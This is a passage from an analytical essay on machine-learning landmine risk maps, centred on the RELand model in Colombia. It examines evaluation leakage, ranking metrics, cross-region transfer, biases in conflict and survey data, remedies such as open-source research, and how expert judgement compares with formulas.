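These weights come from a part of the network called a feature mask, which multiplies each feature by its weight before RELand calculates a score. A function called SparseMax produces the weights, makes them add up to one, and can set small ones to exactly zero. The researchers adapted this design from TabNet, a neural network for tables of data. TabNet computes a separate mask for every square, whereas RELand averages over the whole training set and uses one mask everywhere.

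Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, explains that demining organisations asked for an interpretable model because they have to tell communities why some areas come first. With the mask, a team can say that incidents within 500 metres count most and that livestock land also matters. The researchers find the livestock weight plausible because it is hard to lay mines where grazing animals could set them off.

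That is useful but limited. The mask is identical for every square and doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a farmer can't use it to learn why the next valley was ranked ahead of hers. It is also less sparse than its name implies. In the final version, every feature keeps a weight of at least 0.67%, and some of the more heavily weighted ones would be awkward to explain at a village meeting. The largest weight outside the incident features, 4.8%, belongs to a category for cold, humid climates. Distance to coca crops gets 0.75%, about half the average, although armed groups used mines to protect coca. Other features may carry the same information, but a resident who remembers the coca fields could reasonably doubt the explanation.

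### Why whole municipalities stay out of training

A hazardous area can cover several neighbouring squares, and neighbours have nearly the same terrain, climate and distance to old incidents. If a developer assigns squares to training and testing at random, most test squares will have close neighbours in the training set. A model can then do well on the test by copying a neighbour's label, which it can't do in a municipality where nobody has searched anything.

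Dulce Rubio and colleagues therefore trained the model on 14 municipalities and tested it on the fifteenth, repeating this until they had tested it on all 15. Colombian organisations plan demining by municipality, so this split resembles how they would use the model. The researchers don't report results for a random split, so it is unknown how much one would inflate the model's measured performance in Antioquia.

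A Lebanese study gives some idea of how high accuracy scores can be without this precaution. In *A location-based model using GIS with machine learning, and a human-based approach*, Saliba, Tout and colleagues (2024) divided land within a kilometre of old confrontation lines into about 630,000 squares, each 10 metres on a side. Their best model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It classified about 97% of squares correctly in cross-validation, compared with the 71% that would have been correct if every square had been labelled "not mined".

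But Saliba and colleagues did not hold out any region for testing. They note that many minefields cover less than 1,000 square metres, or about ten squares, so a test square could easily touch training squares from the same minefield. The two most influential features were distance to forest and elevation, which barely change over 10 metres. The 97% mostly measures how well the model fills gaps in a map that deminers have already drawn, and it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in an unsurveyed district. The model might still help a team that has cleared half a minefield and wants to know where the rest lies.

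Some earlier studies used an even weaker test. *Comparison of spatial and aspatial logistic regression models for landmine risk mapping* (Schultz, Alegría and colleagues, 2016) mapped risk in five classes across a 160-square-kilometre municipality in Bosnia and Herzegovina and a 4,500-square-kilometre region of Colombia. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. According to Dulce Rubio and colleagues, this study and a 2019 one by Rafique and colleagues reported performance only on the data used for training. A model can fit its training data well and still fail to predict an unknown pattern.

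RELand's own test may have a smaller leak. Its developers trained for 500 rounds and kept the version that did best in validation, but the only validation data they describe are the squares of the held-out municipality. If they chose the version by its score on those squares, the results are somewhat optimistic, because a team entering a new municipality does not yet know which squares contain mines and cannot choose a version this way. This would inflate the neural networks' scores but not those of a simple rule based on distance.

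### How to grade a ranking

The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen mined square above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives about 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Precision is the share of flagged squares that contain mines. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision, measured each time a team working down the ranked list reaches another mined square. Random guessing gives an area close to the share of all squares that contain mines.

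ROC area and precision-recall area can differ widely when hazards are rare. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 2,000 squares with 32 mined, a model ranks 100 clean squares first and all 32 mined ones next. A team that visited only the top 100 squares would find no mines. The ROC area is still about 95%, because the mined squares outrank nearly all the clean ones, but the precision-recall area is only about 14%.

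Mean reverse height, the average number of clean squares ranked above a mined one, looks like a separate measure of wasted visits. Within a single municipality it is actually the ROC area in different units. Ignoring ties, if there are N clean squares, then

mean reverse height = N × (1 − ROC area)

with the ROC area written as a fraction. The paper's fourth measure, height, is the same shortfall multiplied by the number of mined squares. Improvement on three of the four measures is therefore close to one piece of evidence, although averaging across municipalities gives large ones more influence on reverse height. The precision-recall area is the only one that adds much.

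### Results within Antioquia

The table shows averages over the 15 held-out municipalities. A logistic regression with distance as its only input ranks squares by how close they are to a past incident, which is the rule Dulce Rubio labels "current" practice.

| Model | ROC area (%) | Precision-recall area (%) | Mean reverse height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to past incident only, logistic regression | 86.4 | 17.1 | 227 |
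| Distance to past incident only, neural network | 87.5 | 18.7 | 203 |
| All features except that distance, logistic regression | 67.6 | 5.4 | 573 |
| All features, logistic regression | 86.5 | 25.1 | 258 |
| All features, neural network | 89.3 | 27.7 | 198 |
| All features, neural network with invariance penalty | 94.2 | 31.7 | 107 |
| All features, TabNet | 92.3 | 26.4 | 133 |
| RELand | 92.9 | 29.0 | 132 |

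RELand beats the distance rule on every measure, and its ROC area varies much less between municipalities, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points against 11.5. For safety, this consistency may matter more than the higher average, since an organisation working in one municipality depends on how well the model performs there.

The table is less clear about why RELand does better. The invariance penalty nearly halves the reverse height of an ordinary neural network, from 198 to 107, but TabNet reaches 133 without any penalty, nearly identical to RELand. The network with the best results is a black box, so using RELand for its mask means accepting somewhat worse performance. The extra features also have little value alone and help mainly when they refine estimates based on the incident records.

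The support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary best separating two classes, did worst. Without the distance feature its ROC area was 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Kischelewski and colleagues report that in the 2019 study by Rafique and colleagues, the support vector machine beat logistic regression and carried over better between regions. The stricter test may explain the reversal, but the settings may also explain it. Dulce Rubio and colleagues set the penalty on misclassified squares to 0.00001, while Saliba and colleagues settled on 10 after a systematic search. The two datasets differ a great deal, but a penalty a million times smaller may have left the model barely able to learn.

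The comparison with "current" practice shows that RELand outperforms the simplest method a planner might use, which relies on one distance. GICHD's *Problem Statement 1* (2025) describes planners who estimate hazardous areas by expert judgement, supported by historical records, known contamination patterns, terrain analysis and satellite imagery. A planner who has all of that and also hears from residents has far more information than one distance provides.

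#### One municipality can move the average

RELand's precision-recall area has a standard deviation of 22 points around its average of 29, and the range runs from 0 to 100%.

| Municipality | Squares that contain mines (%) | ROC area (%) | Precision-recall area (%) | Mean reverse height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Unión | 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Granada | 11.38 | 89 | 42 | 79 |
| San Francisco | 1.90 | 97 | 39 | 44 |
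| Sonsón | 1.60 | 92 | 19 | 432 |
| Alejandría | 0.97 | 84 | 3 | 93 |
| Chigorodó | 0.03 | 83 | 0 | 493 |

The figures for Chigorodó imply that it had a single mined square, with 493 clean squares covering about 123 square kilometres ranked above it. La Unión probably also had only one mined square, which RELand ranked first.

Without La Unión, RELand's average precision-recall area would fall from 29 to about 24. The distance rule cannot have matched RELand's perfect score there, because its results vary too little between municipalities. Depending on the rule's actual score, La Unión alone accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of RELand's 12-point lead. The researchers call the improvement significant, but they report no statistical test, and with only 15 municipalities and this much variation, chance could have played a large part.

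#### The claim about clearance time

Dulce Rubio writes that RELand halves false alarms and clearance time. The claim is based on a 42% fall in mean reverse height, from 227 to 132. This metric counts squares in a simulated ranking, and nobody measured how long a team took to clear land.

Converting the number of squares into hours would require each clean square to take equally long, regardless of travel or terrain. It would also require clean squares to take up most of the total time, although deminers work slowly where there are mines. A better search order also does not reduce the area that a team has to examine under the land release rules. Communities near the mines may get help sooner, which is a real benefit, but the operation could still end on the same day.

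#### From scores to working areas

A list of scattered squares is hard to work from, because teams have to move people, dogs and equipment between them. In the 2024 article, Dulce Rubio adds a step that selects compact clusters within a budget. Each pair of squares i and j earns a reward of

uᵢⱼ = √(rᵢrⱼ) · exp(−λdᵢⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their risk scores, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ here controls how quickly the reward fades with distance. The program chooses the set of squares with the highest total reward whose combined cost stays within the budget. Two risky squares side by side earn more than two equally risky squares at opposite ends of a municipality.

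The selection depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, but the published measures assess only the order. Dulce Rubio and colleagues see an advantage in RELand's scores for El Carmen de Viboral spreading across the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the map easier to read. However, only 2% of the squares there contain mines, so many of those scores are probably too high to treat as probabilities. A square that scores 0.8 could have much less than an 80% chance of containing mines.

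### The transfer to Bolívar

Organisations will often want a model for a place with no cleared municipalities nearby. To simulate this, Dulce Rubio and colleagues trained on all of Antioquia and tested on five municipalities in Bolívar, a different department. They then ran an easier test, fine-tuning the model on four of the five municipalities and testing it on the remaining one.

| Model | ROC area, Antioquia training only (%) | Precision-recall area, Antioquia training only (%) | ROC area, fine-tuned (%) | Precision-recall area, fine-tuned (%) |
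|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, distance to past incident only | 90.0 | 13.1 | 91.1 | 13.3 |
| Neural network, all features | 87.8 | 3.9 | 79.0 | 4.3 |
| TabNet | 93.9 | 5.9 | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| RELand | 93.7 | 10.4 | 94.9 | 2.9 |

RELand still ranked squares well overall. Its mean reverse height was 247, compared with 322 for the distance-only network, and fine-tuning lowered it to 174. But the distance-only network had the higher precision-recall area both before and after fine-tuning, and the gap was large after it. RELand moved mined squares up from the middle and bottom of the list but dropped some from the very top.

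Adding features could also make predictions worse. The ordinary network with all 70 features did worse on every measure than the network with one, and fine-tuning raised its mean reverse height from 722 to 1,535. It had presumably learned patterns in Antioquia that did not hold in Bolívar. RELand avoided most of this damage, so its compact design and invariance penalty may be more useful in other regions than the results within Antioquia suggest.

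All these comparisons rest on only about 30 mined squares across the five municipalities, an estimate worked back from the reported percentages. More than two-thirds of them were in Zambrano, while Cartagena de Indias and San Juan Nepomuceno seem to have had one each. Córdoba apparently had two, and RELand's precision-recall area there dropped from 27% to 1% after fine-tuning, which could happen if a single square slipped from near the top of the ranking to around the hundredth place. The simple network's average of 13.1 has a standard deviation of 19.5. The data don't establish whether distance alone is the better guide in a new region.

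For an organisation in that position, the best approach depends on how much land it can visit. If it can visit only a few dozen squares in the first season, it has little reason to follow RELand's ranking over the incident records, because RELand's advantage disappeared at the top of the list. If it intends to cover most of the municipality, following RELand's ranking could get it to the less obvious mined squares sooner. It could start near past incidents and use the model to order the remaining squares. Fine-tuning on a handful of nearby municipalities is risky when most of them contain almost no mines to learn from.

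The older methods offer no easy alternative. Schultz and colleagues also fitted a version of logistic regression in which the weights vary from place to place. The local effects varied significantly within the Bosnian municipality's 160 square kilometres but were more uniform in Colombia. Dulce Rubio and colleagues left this kind of model out of their comparison because it gets its local weights from nearby training squares and so has almost no data for a distant region. If the link between terrain and mines can change within one municipality, as it did in Bosnia, an organisation can't infer much about Ukraine or Syria from agreement between two Colombian departments.

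### Afghanistan without confirmed safe land

Few places have as many as 15 municipalities where clearance teams have finished their work. *Desk-AId* (2024) describes a model for Afghanistan that supports the desk assessment before survey, using geographic, socioeconomic and past conflict data. The developers had records of confirmed hazardous areas but not of confirmed safe ones, so they had to choose points to represent safe land.

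That choice affects how hard the test is. Afghanistan has a lot of empty desert and high mountains, so if developers place the stand-in points at random, many will probably be easy to tell from a minefield beside a village road. Survey teams need help with the harder comparison, between the field beside the road and the one next to it.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues also tested RELand on every square in a municipality, including many that were obviously unlikely to contain mines, and ranking those squares correctly raised its score. If they had tested it only on squares near known hazards in Bolívar, its ROC area of 94% might have been much lower. Finding out whether RELand or the Afghan model is better would require running both on the same land.

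Kischelewski and colleagues call for standard test data for this reason. So far, newer work has not produced a shared test for regional risk maps. *RestoreAI* (2025) addresses a later stage of clearance, estimating where explosives remain from the pattern of mines already found. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface mines in images from drones and ground vehicles, argues that for a task this dangerous, detectors must be tested under changed conditions as well as on images similar to their training data. A benchmark for risk maps could apply the same idea by holding out whole countries and scoring land near known hazards separately from land far from them.

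### What old clearance records cannot replay

A retrospective test can show that one ranking would have led to the known mines sooner than another, so it is useful for screening out weak models. An organisation has no reason to give survey teams a model that does no better than guessing on old records, and a model that fails in another department needs more work before anyone relies on it there.

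But teams found the known mines mainly by following the same incident records that RELand uses. A square far from any incident may count as clean partly because nobody searched it thoroughly. If RELand correctly warned of mines there, the warning would be counted as an error.

A test against past clearance records also never includes a team making a decision. Suppose planners can send surveyors to 200 squares, and the model's top 200 includes 180 they would have chosen anyway. The model can then change at most 20 of their choices. If the model's other 20 squares include two mined ones that the planners would have missed, the map is valuable. If the planners had local reasons for their own 20, following the model could leave the team worse off. The model's ROC area would be the same in both cases.

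The Antioquia data cannot separate them, because the data include the search results but not the planners' own rankings. They also don't show how surveyors would have responded to a score. A high score might lead a surveyor to spend an extra day interviewing former combatants, while a low one might lead them to accept the first "no" and leave. Any mines there would then stay in the ground, and a later model could learn from a record that wrongly labels the area as free of mines. To measure either effect, an organisation would have to ask its planners to write down their choices before they open the map, and then record which ones they changed.

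## What conflict data leave out

A clearance record can mislead a model even if every entry was correct when someone wrote it. A mine may injure a farmer in a village where nobody reports accidents, or lie in a valley that surveyors can't enter. Surveyors may have checked only the fields they already suspected, and an armed group may have laid new mines in a field since the deminers left. All four cases can appear in a database as an empty square on the map, but they distort a model in different ways and call for different remedies.

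### Violence that nobody reports

Suppose two districts each have 100 violent incidents a year. Journalists and aid agencies report 80 in the first district but only 20 in the second, which has few roads and little phone signal. A model trained on these reports rates the first district as four times as dangerous as the second.

More data of the same kind don't correct this. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, and the model is fitted only to that product. If incidents are independent, one year of data puts the ratio of violence in the first district to violence in the second between about 2.5 and 6.5 with 95% confidence, and ten years narrow it to between 3.4 and 4.7. The true ratio is 1, so more data only narrow the estimate around a wrong value. If violence in the second district doubled, the model would still rate it as half as dangerous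 as the first.

Several older landmine studies used incident reports as labels, which teaches a model that places with few reports are safe. RELand uses the distance to the nearest past incident as an input, so a mined square beside an unreported accident gets too low a score. Testing a model against the same reports reveals neither problem, because the test data omit the same incidents.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, measured reporting bias in Afghanistan. He used a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks and coded which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear. When he analyzed only the attacks in the news, phone coverage seemed to increase violence, but the effect disappeared with the full military data. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl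 and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his work and states that international news reported only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in 2008.

Weidmann also questioned a 2013 study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, which had found that phone coverage increased violence in Africa. He reasoned that an attack that kills 20 people makes the news with or without a phone signal, so an effect due to reporting should shrink as attacks get deadlier. He found this pattern in the African data, but Hollenbach and Pierskalla did not find it in their own version of the test. They also added invented events to areas without coverage, and the link between phones and violence held even when they assumed that 25% of events there were missing. That share is low compared with the Afghan figure, although a dataset that also uses local sources should miss less than the international news does.

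The bias can affect a risk map whichever side is right about how phones affect violence. Hollenbach and Pierskalla themselves argue that small events are the most likely to go unreported in areas without phone coverage, and most landmine accidents are small. In Colombia, 126 of the 136 recorded victims of mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025 survived, according to UNMAS's *Humanitarian Context in the Mine Action Sector* (2025).

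Reports that do reach a database may have the wrong location. In another study of Afghanistan, Weidmann found that news-based records were fairly accurate about the district but much less accurate at finer scales, especially in remote or dangerous areas. District-level accuracy is too coarse for squares as small as RELand's. If a coder knows only the district and places an accident at its main town, the accident raises the town's score instead of the mined hillside's.

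### How ACLED and UCDP differ

Much of the research on conflict relies on two datasets. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) covers political violence broadly, including protests and events without deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts three kinds of deadly organised violence, each with a threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year.

Conflict datasets can differ widely on the same country. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke (2023), in *Political instability patterns are obscured by conflict dataset scope conditions*, wrote that ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021 and UCDP only 28. Öberg (2025), UCDP's director, replied in *Measurement Sophistry* that the 28 came from only one of UCDP's categories. In total, UCDP had recorded almost 19,000 deaths, more than twice ACLED's figure, but its coders could identify only 110 of the dead as civilians and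 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as unknown. Each side was defending its own dataset, and neither had an independent count to check against. A model trained to predict civilian deaths in Mexico would have about 60 times as many in its training data if it used ACLED instead of UCDP, mainly because the two projects treat victims of uncertain status differently.

Less visible events are even harder to record. Öberg cites a comparison of troop movements in Darfur in which the records of a UN mission and those of ACLED had no events in common. This is a concern for landmine models, which often use traces of armed groups as inputs.

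Coverage also changes over time. ACLED warns that its data on gang violence in Colombia will begin only in January 2026, and that new sources raised its event counts for Haiti by about 5% from January 2025. A model that doesn't account for these changes could treat them as changes in the violence.

Some missing events are added later. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every week for almost a year. For the week of 17 June 2024, the first download showed 445 events, but by December the count for that week had reached 870. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner, as did events in democracies. In Cameroon, unreported events were most likely to enter the data around the thirteenth week.

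Because these delays follow a pattern, analysts could estimate the final count from the early one, as epidemiologists do with disease cases. They would need to save each week's version of the data, which would also make retrospective tests of forecasting models fairer. A developer who tests a model on the completed record gives it about twice as many recent events as a planner would have had at the time.

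Language models learn from news coverage, which is even more uneven. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted English-language news articles per ACLED event in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. Part of this gap reflects political interest rather than war reporting, but even Ukraine, with 4.21, had about 15 times Myanmar's rate.

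Nemkova then gave two language models a country's name and a date and asked whether deaths would rise by more than 30% over the next month. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries, but only 53 had one. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, where five occurred. A logistic regression that used eleven figures from the preceding weeks, and no country names, predicted all five, though more than three-quarters of its warnings in those countries were false. Giving the language models recent event counts made their forecasts for the least-covered countries worse. Both language models are now outdated, and newer ones may not fail in the same way. But the labels came from ACLED, so even a perfect score would show only that a model could predict what ACLED records.

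### Places that surveyors can't reach

Colombia had declared 935 of its 1,121 municipalities mine-free by the end of 2024. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), these were largely the accessible and easier ones. Another 102 had yet to receive any intervention because insecurity kept surveyors from establishing how much land was contaminated. Most are in areas with ethnic minorities, particularly Indigenous reserves along the borders with Brazil and Peru and Afro-Colombian communities on the Pacific coast.

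Surveyors have mapped about 3 square kilometres of suspected and confirmed mined land in the whole country, but Mine Action Review estimates the true total at 20.

A developer has no good way to handle the 17 missing municipalities. If the developer labels them free of mines, the model learns that border forest and Pacific rivers are safe. If the developer leaves them out, the model trains only on places that were safe enough to survey, and its scores for the rest are guesses about different terrain and an ongoing war. RELand's test on held-out municipalities can't measure this error because deminers had been able to finish work in all of them.

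Losing access to an area can also make conditions there appear to improve. In 2026 a food security analysis of Sudan covered only 56 of 195 localities and settlements for displaced people, with about 8.3 million of the country's 47.5 million inhabitants, whereas earlier analyses had covered the whole country. The regional working group that published the figures, FSNWG (2026), warned that its totals for East and Central Africa were not comparable with earlier ones and were probably too low. An automated system that compared only the totals could report that hunger had fallen.

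### No mines, or no inspection

Even where surveyors can travel, they choose which places to inspect. The resulting data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the inspected places.

Suppose an area has 1,000 squares. Surveyors visit the 100 where residents have reported something suspicious and find mines in 20. Of the 900 they skip, 9 also contain mines, but nothing in the database shows this. A developer who counts every unvisited square as free of mines gets a base rate of 2%, when the true figure is 2.9%. One who trains only on the visited squares gets 20%. The first model underestimates the risk in the unvisited squares, while the second overestimates it almost everywhere because its inputs don't include the residents' reports that guided the surveyors.

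Colombian records miss some mined areas and include others that contain no anti-personnel mines. In 2024, demining organisations found 149 unrecorded mined areas, covering about 24 hectares. Yet half of the mined areas that teams cleared that year turned out to contain no anti-personnel mines, according to Mine Action Review. Labels based on a survey are therefore uncertain until someone digs, even those that mark an area as hazardous.

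A model that directs surveys can worsen the selection bias in its training data, because low-scoring squares get no visits and stay unlabelled in the next training set. Security concerns also leave gaps in the data. HALO has said that in Colombia it will mark and clear only areas with no strategic value to armed groups, to protect its neutrality. That rule is sensible near active fighters, but HALO's future records will leave out the corridors and guarded sites where those groups have most reason to lay mines.

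### When a correct label expires

In 2025, new contamination or incidents were reported in 27 areas of Colombia that had been declared mine-free and in 46 municipalities that had previously been unaffected. UNMAS also reports 478 explosive incidents for the year, up from 294 in 2024. Bolívar and Antioquia, the two departments where Dulce Rubio and colleagues tested RELand, had the second and third most victims between January and October.

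Some of the 27 declarations were probably correct when officials made them, and others may have been wrong from the start. HALO reported that the areas it newly identified in 2024 probably included both mines laid in the previous two or three years and much older ones. If developers record the date of each label, the model can give old labels less weight, which helps with mines laid after a survey but not with mines the survey missed.

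Even slow recontamination can add more mined squares than the original data recorded. If armed groups laid mines in 1% of a region's clean squares each year, about 5% of the "clean" labels would be wrong after five years. That is three times the share of squares that contained mines in RELand's Colombian data.

Official records may not show new contamination for some time. As of 2025, Colombia had no standard national method for verifying it, so it had not reclassified the affected municipalities. A developer who downloaded the official list would still have found them marked as mine-free. Some groups that had never relied on mines have also started using them to hold strategic corridors, and groups now drop explosives from drones, some of which fail to detonate when they land. Distance to an incident from 2005 does little to predict where these newer mines and unexploded devices will be.

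### Distortion by the warring sides

Armies and armed groups also have reasons to falsify the record. Vesco and colleagues describe a study that compared almost 5,000 casualty reports from the war in Ukraine and found that Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30% and that both sides exaggerated the other's losses. Averaging the two sides' claims does not reliably cancel these errors, since one side may exaggerate more or publish more often.

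Control of territory also distorts conflict data, even when everyone reports honestly. In Syria, human rights groups were more active in areas held by one side, so they documented killings there more completely. A model trained on their records could use who held a town as a measure of how dangerous it was.

*The uncounted dead* (2025) uses evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia to argue that UCDP's coding rules favour governments' accounts. When a government shells or bombs civilians, UCDP consistently codes the deaths as "battle-related" rather than as deliberate targeting. The deaths still count towards UCDP's overall total, so a model of all conflict deaths would lose little. But a model trained only on UCDP's data about attacks on civilians would miss much of the harm from artillery and aircraft, which states are more likely to have than rebel groups.

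Governments do sometimes admit to such violence. Gibilisco and Steinberg, in *Strategic Reporting*, model this as a choice a government makes knowing that a non-governmental organisation might investigate. If they are right, cutting investigators' funding could change what governments disclose as well as what investigators find.

### Sources lost since 2025

Such cuts came in early 2025, when the United States froze foreign aid. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, went offline in January. It had once published dozens of reports a year but published one during the shutdown, in May, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. It returned after about six months and moved to the State Department.

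The service's coverage has been less complete since then. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that the service left Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan out of its regular outlook in August 2026 and had published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the previous autumn. On 31 August the State Department said that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, and that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, suspected that the government did not want its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts. Whichever explanation is right, the gaps are not random, because all three countries had lost US aid and were very short of food.

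The Demographic and Health Surveys, which measure health and living conditions in poorer countries, lost a contract worth $236.8 million. More than two dozen surveys stopped partway, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. A three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation has kept the data online and helped finish some of the surveys, and new ones were under way by January 2026. In May, The DHS Program (2026) warned that its archive still relied on one funder and one operator. Models that estimate poverty from satellite images need household surveys like these as training data, so their errors become harder to correct as the surveys age.

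Mine action also lost observers. In Colombia, HALO temporarily lost up to half of its non-technical survey teams, and the Danish Refugee Council stopped work in Bolívar. If the number of recorded hazards there fell afterwards, a model could not distinguish a decline in mines from a decline in surveying.

### What the remedies repair

No single remedy deals with all four faults, and most add problems of their own.

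| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Places nobody can reach, outdated records of land use | Can't reliably show buried mines; idle land has many causes |
| Open-source research | Events missing from official records | Favours places with phones and public attention; adds false or repeated posts |
| Phone surveys | Unreported events, some unreachable places | Miss people without a phone or signal |
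| Community reporting | Unreported events, hidden mines, expired labels | Depends on trust and memory; can endanger informants |
| Visits to places chosen at random | Selective labels | Slow, and impossible without access |

Satellites pass over the 102 closed municipalities as easily as the rest of Colombia, and repeated images are dated. But satellites measure signs of a problem, which can be ambiguous. FEWS NET (2025) used satellite measures of rainfall and vegetation in projecting hunger in Somalia. These can show that pasture is failing, but not whether a family can still afford food. Similarly, a field in Ukraine may lie idle because it is mined or because its owner has joined the army.

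Open-source research, the collection of legally available public information, has had a larger trial in mine action. Riza and Mathewson (2024), in *The Prioritization of Survey Through Open-Source Research in Ukraine*, describe how HALO mapped more than 100,000 pieces of data from sources such as social media. To decide where survey teams would go first, staff then scored each *hromada*, a local community of several settlements, on reported mines and accidents, damage to infrastructure, conflict events, population density, and whether Russian forces had occupied it or come within 10 kilometres.

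HALO checked the scores with rapid assessments, in which teams visited every settlement in a chosen area and interviewed a few people in each. Riza and Mathewson report that the results matched the priorities "on average". This is encouraging, but an average can hide a contaminated village in a low-priority community, and HALO also built the scores it was checking. The visits may be the more valuable part of the method, because teams went to every settlement whatever its score, so the labels they produced were not limited to settlements chosen by score.

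The posts have the same bias that Weidmann found in the news. A village with no signal produces few videos, and a small population lowers its score further. Scoring occupation separately helps, since an occupied village gets those points even if nobody there has posted anything. Ukraine is an unusually favourable case, with clear front lines and an enormous amount of footage. Riza and Mathewson say that each conflict would need its own scoring system, and that occupied areas and front lines may be harder to establish in an insurgency.

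Phone surveys have one advantage over collected reports: the surveyor knows how many people were asked. In the example of the two districts, suppose 80% of people in the first have phones and 20% in the second. If phone owners experience as much violence as their neighbours, the measured rate per person will be the same in both districts, and the false fourfold gap disappears. But if the few phone owners in the second district all live in its one safe town, the survey will make the district look safer than it is. Armed groups can also cut off phone service, as the Taliban did when they ordered phone towers switched off at night.

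Local people may know things that no remote source can show. In Colombia, former FARC fighters have been telling a UN-supported project where they laid mines and how they used them. Their accounts can fill gaps in old records but won't reveal mines that other groups have laid since. Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, warn that trust, fear, language and power affect what people say before their answers become data. They helped found KoboToolbox, a widely used survey platform, so they have a stake in the continued collection of such answers. Still, a farmer who lives beside an armed group may have good reason to tell a stranger that a hillside has no mines.

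Vinck and Pham also reject the cheaper option of asking a language model to answer as the affected community would. Their main objection is that people have a right to speak for themselves. A practical objection is that a model imitating villagers in Myanmar would have little to draw on beyond the thin coverage that Nemkova measured, and no information about a mine that nobody has reported.

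## Experts, trained models and knowledge-based models compared

When records are as patchy as those from Colombia's closed municipalities, a planner has two alternatives to a trained model: asking people who know the area or the armed group, or using a knowledge-based model, which applies written rules. The second is probably the kind of alternative that Dulce Rubio and colleagues raised but did not test. Both still need data, because experts' experience also has gaps and someone has to check whether the model's rules are true.

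### Formulas against unaided experts

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for about a century. Grove and Meehl trace the comparison to 1928 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). That year, the sociologist Burgess published the outcomes of 3,000 parole cases in Illinois. For each offender he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

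When Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954, there were about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas, and the formula had matched or beaten the experts in all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl count, the formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference as large as 60% correct against 50% counted as clear. The experts always had at least the information the formula used, and in most studies they had more. Their training and years of experience made little difference.

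Surveyors and food analysts are probably not exempt from this pattern. But the formulas relied on information that people had already gathered, including expert impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman built a scale from 30 items, including highly interpretive judgements about each patient's character. The scale correctly identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff, deciding in conference, identified 49%. The clinical impressions were evidently useful, but the scale combined them better than the staff did.

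Survey teams could divide the work in the same way. A surveyor would record how long a field has lain unused, how many residents avoid it and how sure each witness seemed, and a formula fitted to past clearance results would weigh the answers. The surveyor would still be needed to conduct the interviews.

Meehl also allowed for an exception, which psychologists now call the broken-leg problem. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Surveys turn up similar facts, such as when a former combatant points to the path he mined. But experts may see such exceptions too often. Those in the 136 studies were free to depart from the obvious indicators whenever they liked, and doing so rarely improved their predictions.

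### When a surveyor's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities, which requires practice and prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who senses that an infant is falling ill meets both conditions. Experts who forecast world politics years ahead don't meet the first, and Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than attentive newspaper readers.

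When an army lays landmines in rows, at set spacings and in front of its own positions, a former officer can recognise the pattern. An armed group that mines a coca field one year and a school path the next is harder to predict, though a commander may have habits that his former fighters know.

Feedback is the bigger problem, because in some jobs experts get it late or never. A deminer who digs up the source of a signal learns within minutes whether it was a mine. A surveyor who marks a field as hazardous may wait years for a clearance team to check it, and may have changed jobs by then. A surveyor who removes a field from the list of suspected hazards usually hears nothing, which feels like success whether the field has no mines or nobody has stepped on one yet.

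Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which an early twentieth-century physician felt patients' tongues to tell who was about to develop typhoid. He was often right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself. Twenty years without an accident on the fields they cancelled could leave surveyors just as overconfident, even though they don't cause the outcomes they predict. Their intuition therefore deserves more trust on where a familiar force would have placed its mines than on which land is safe.

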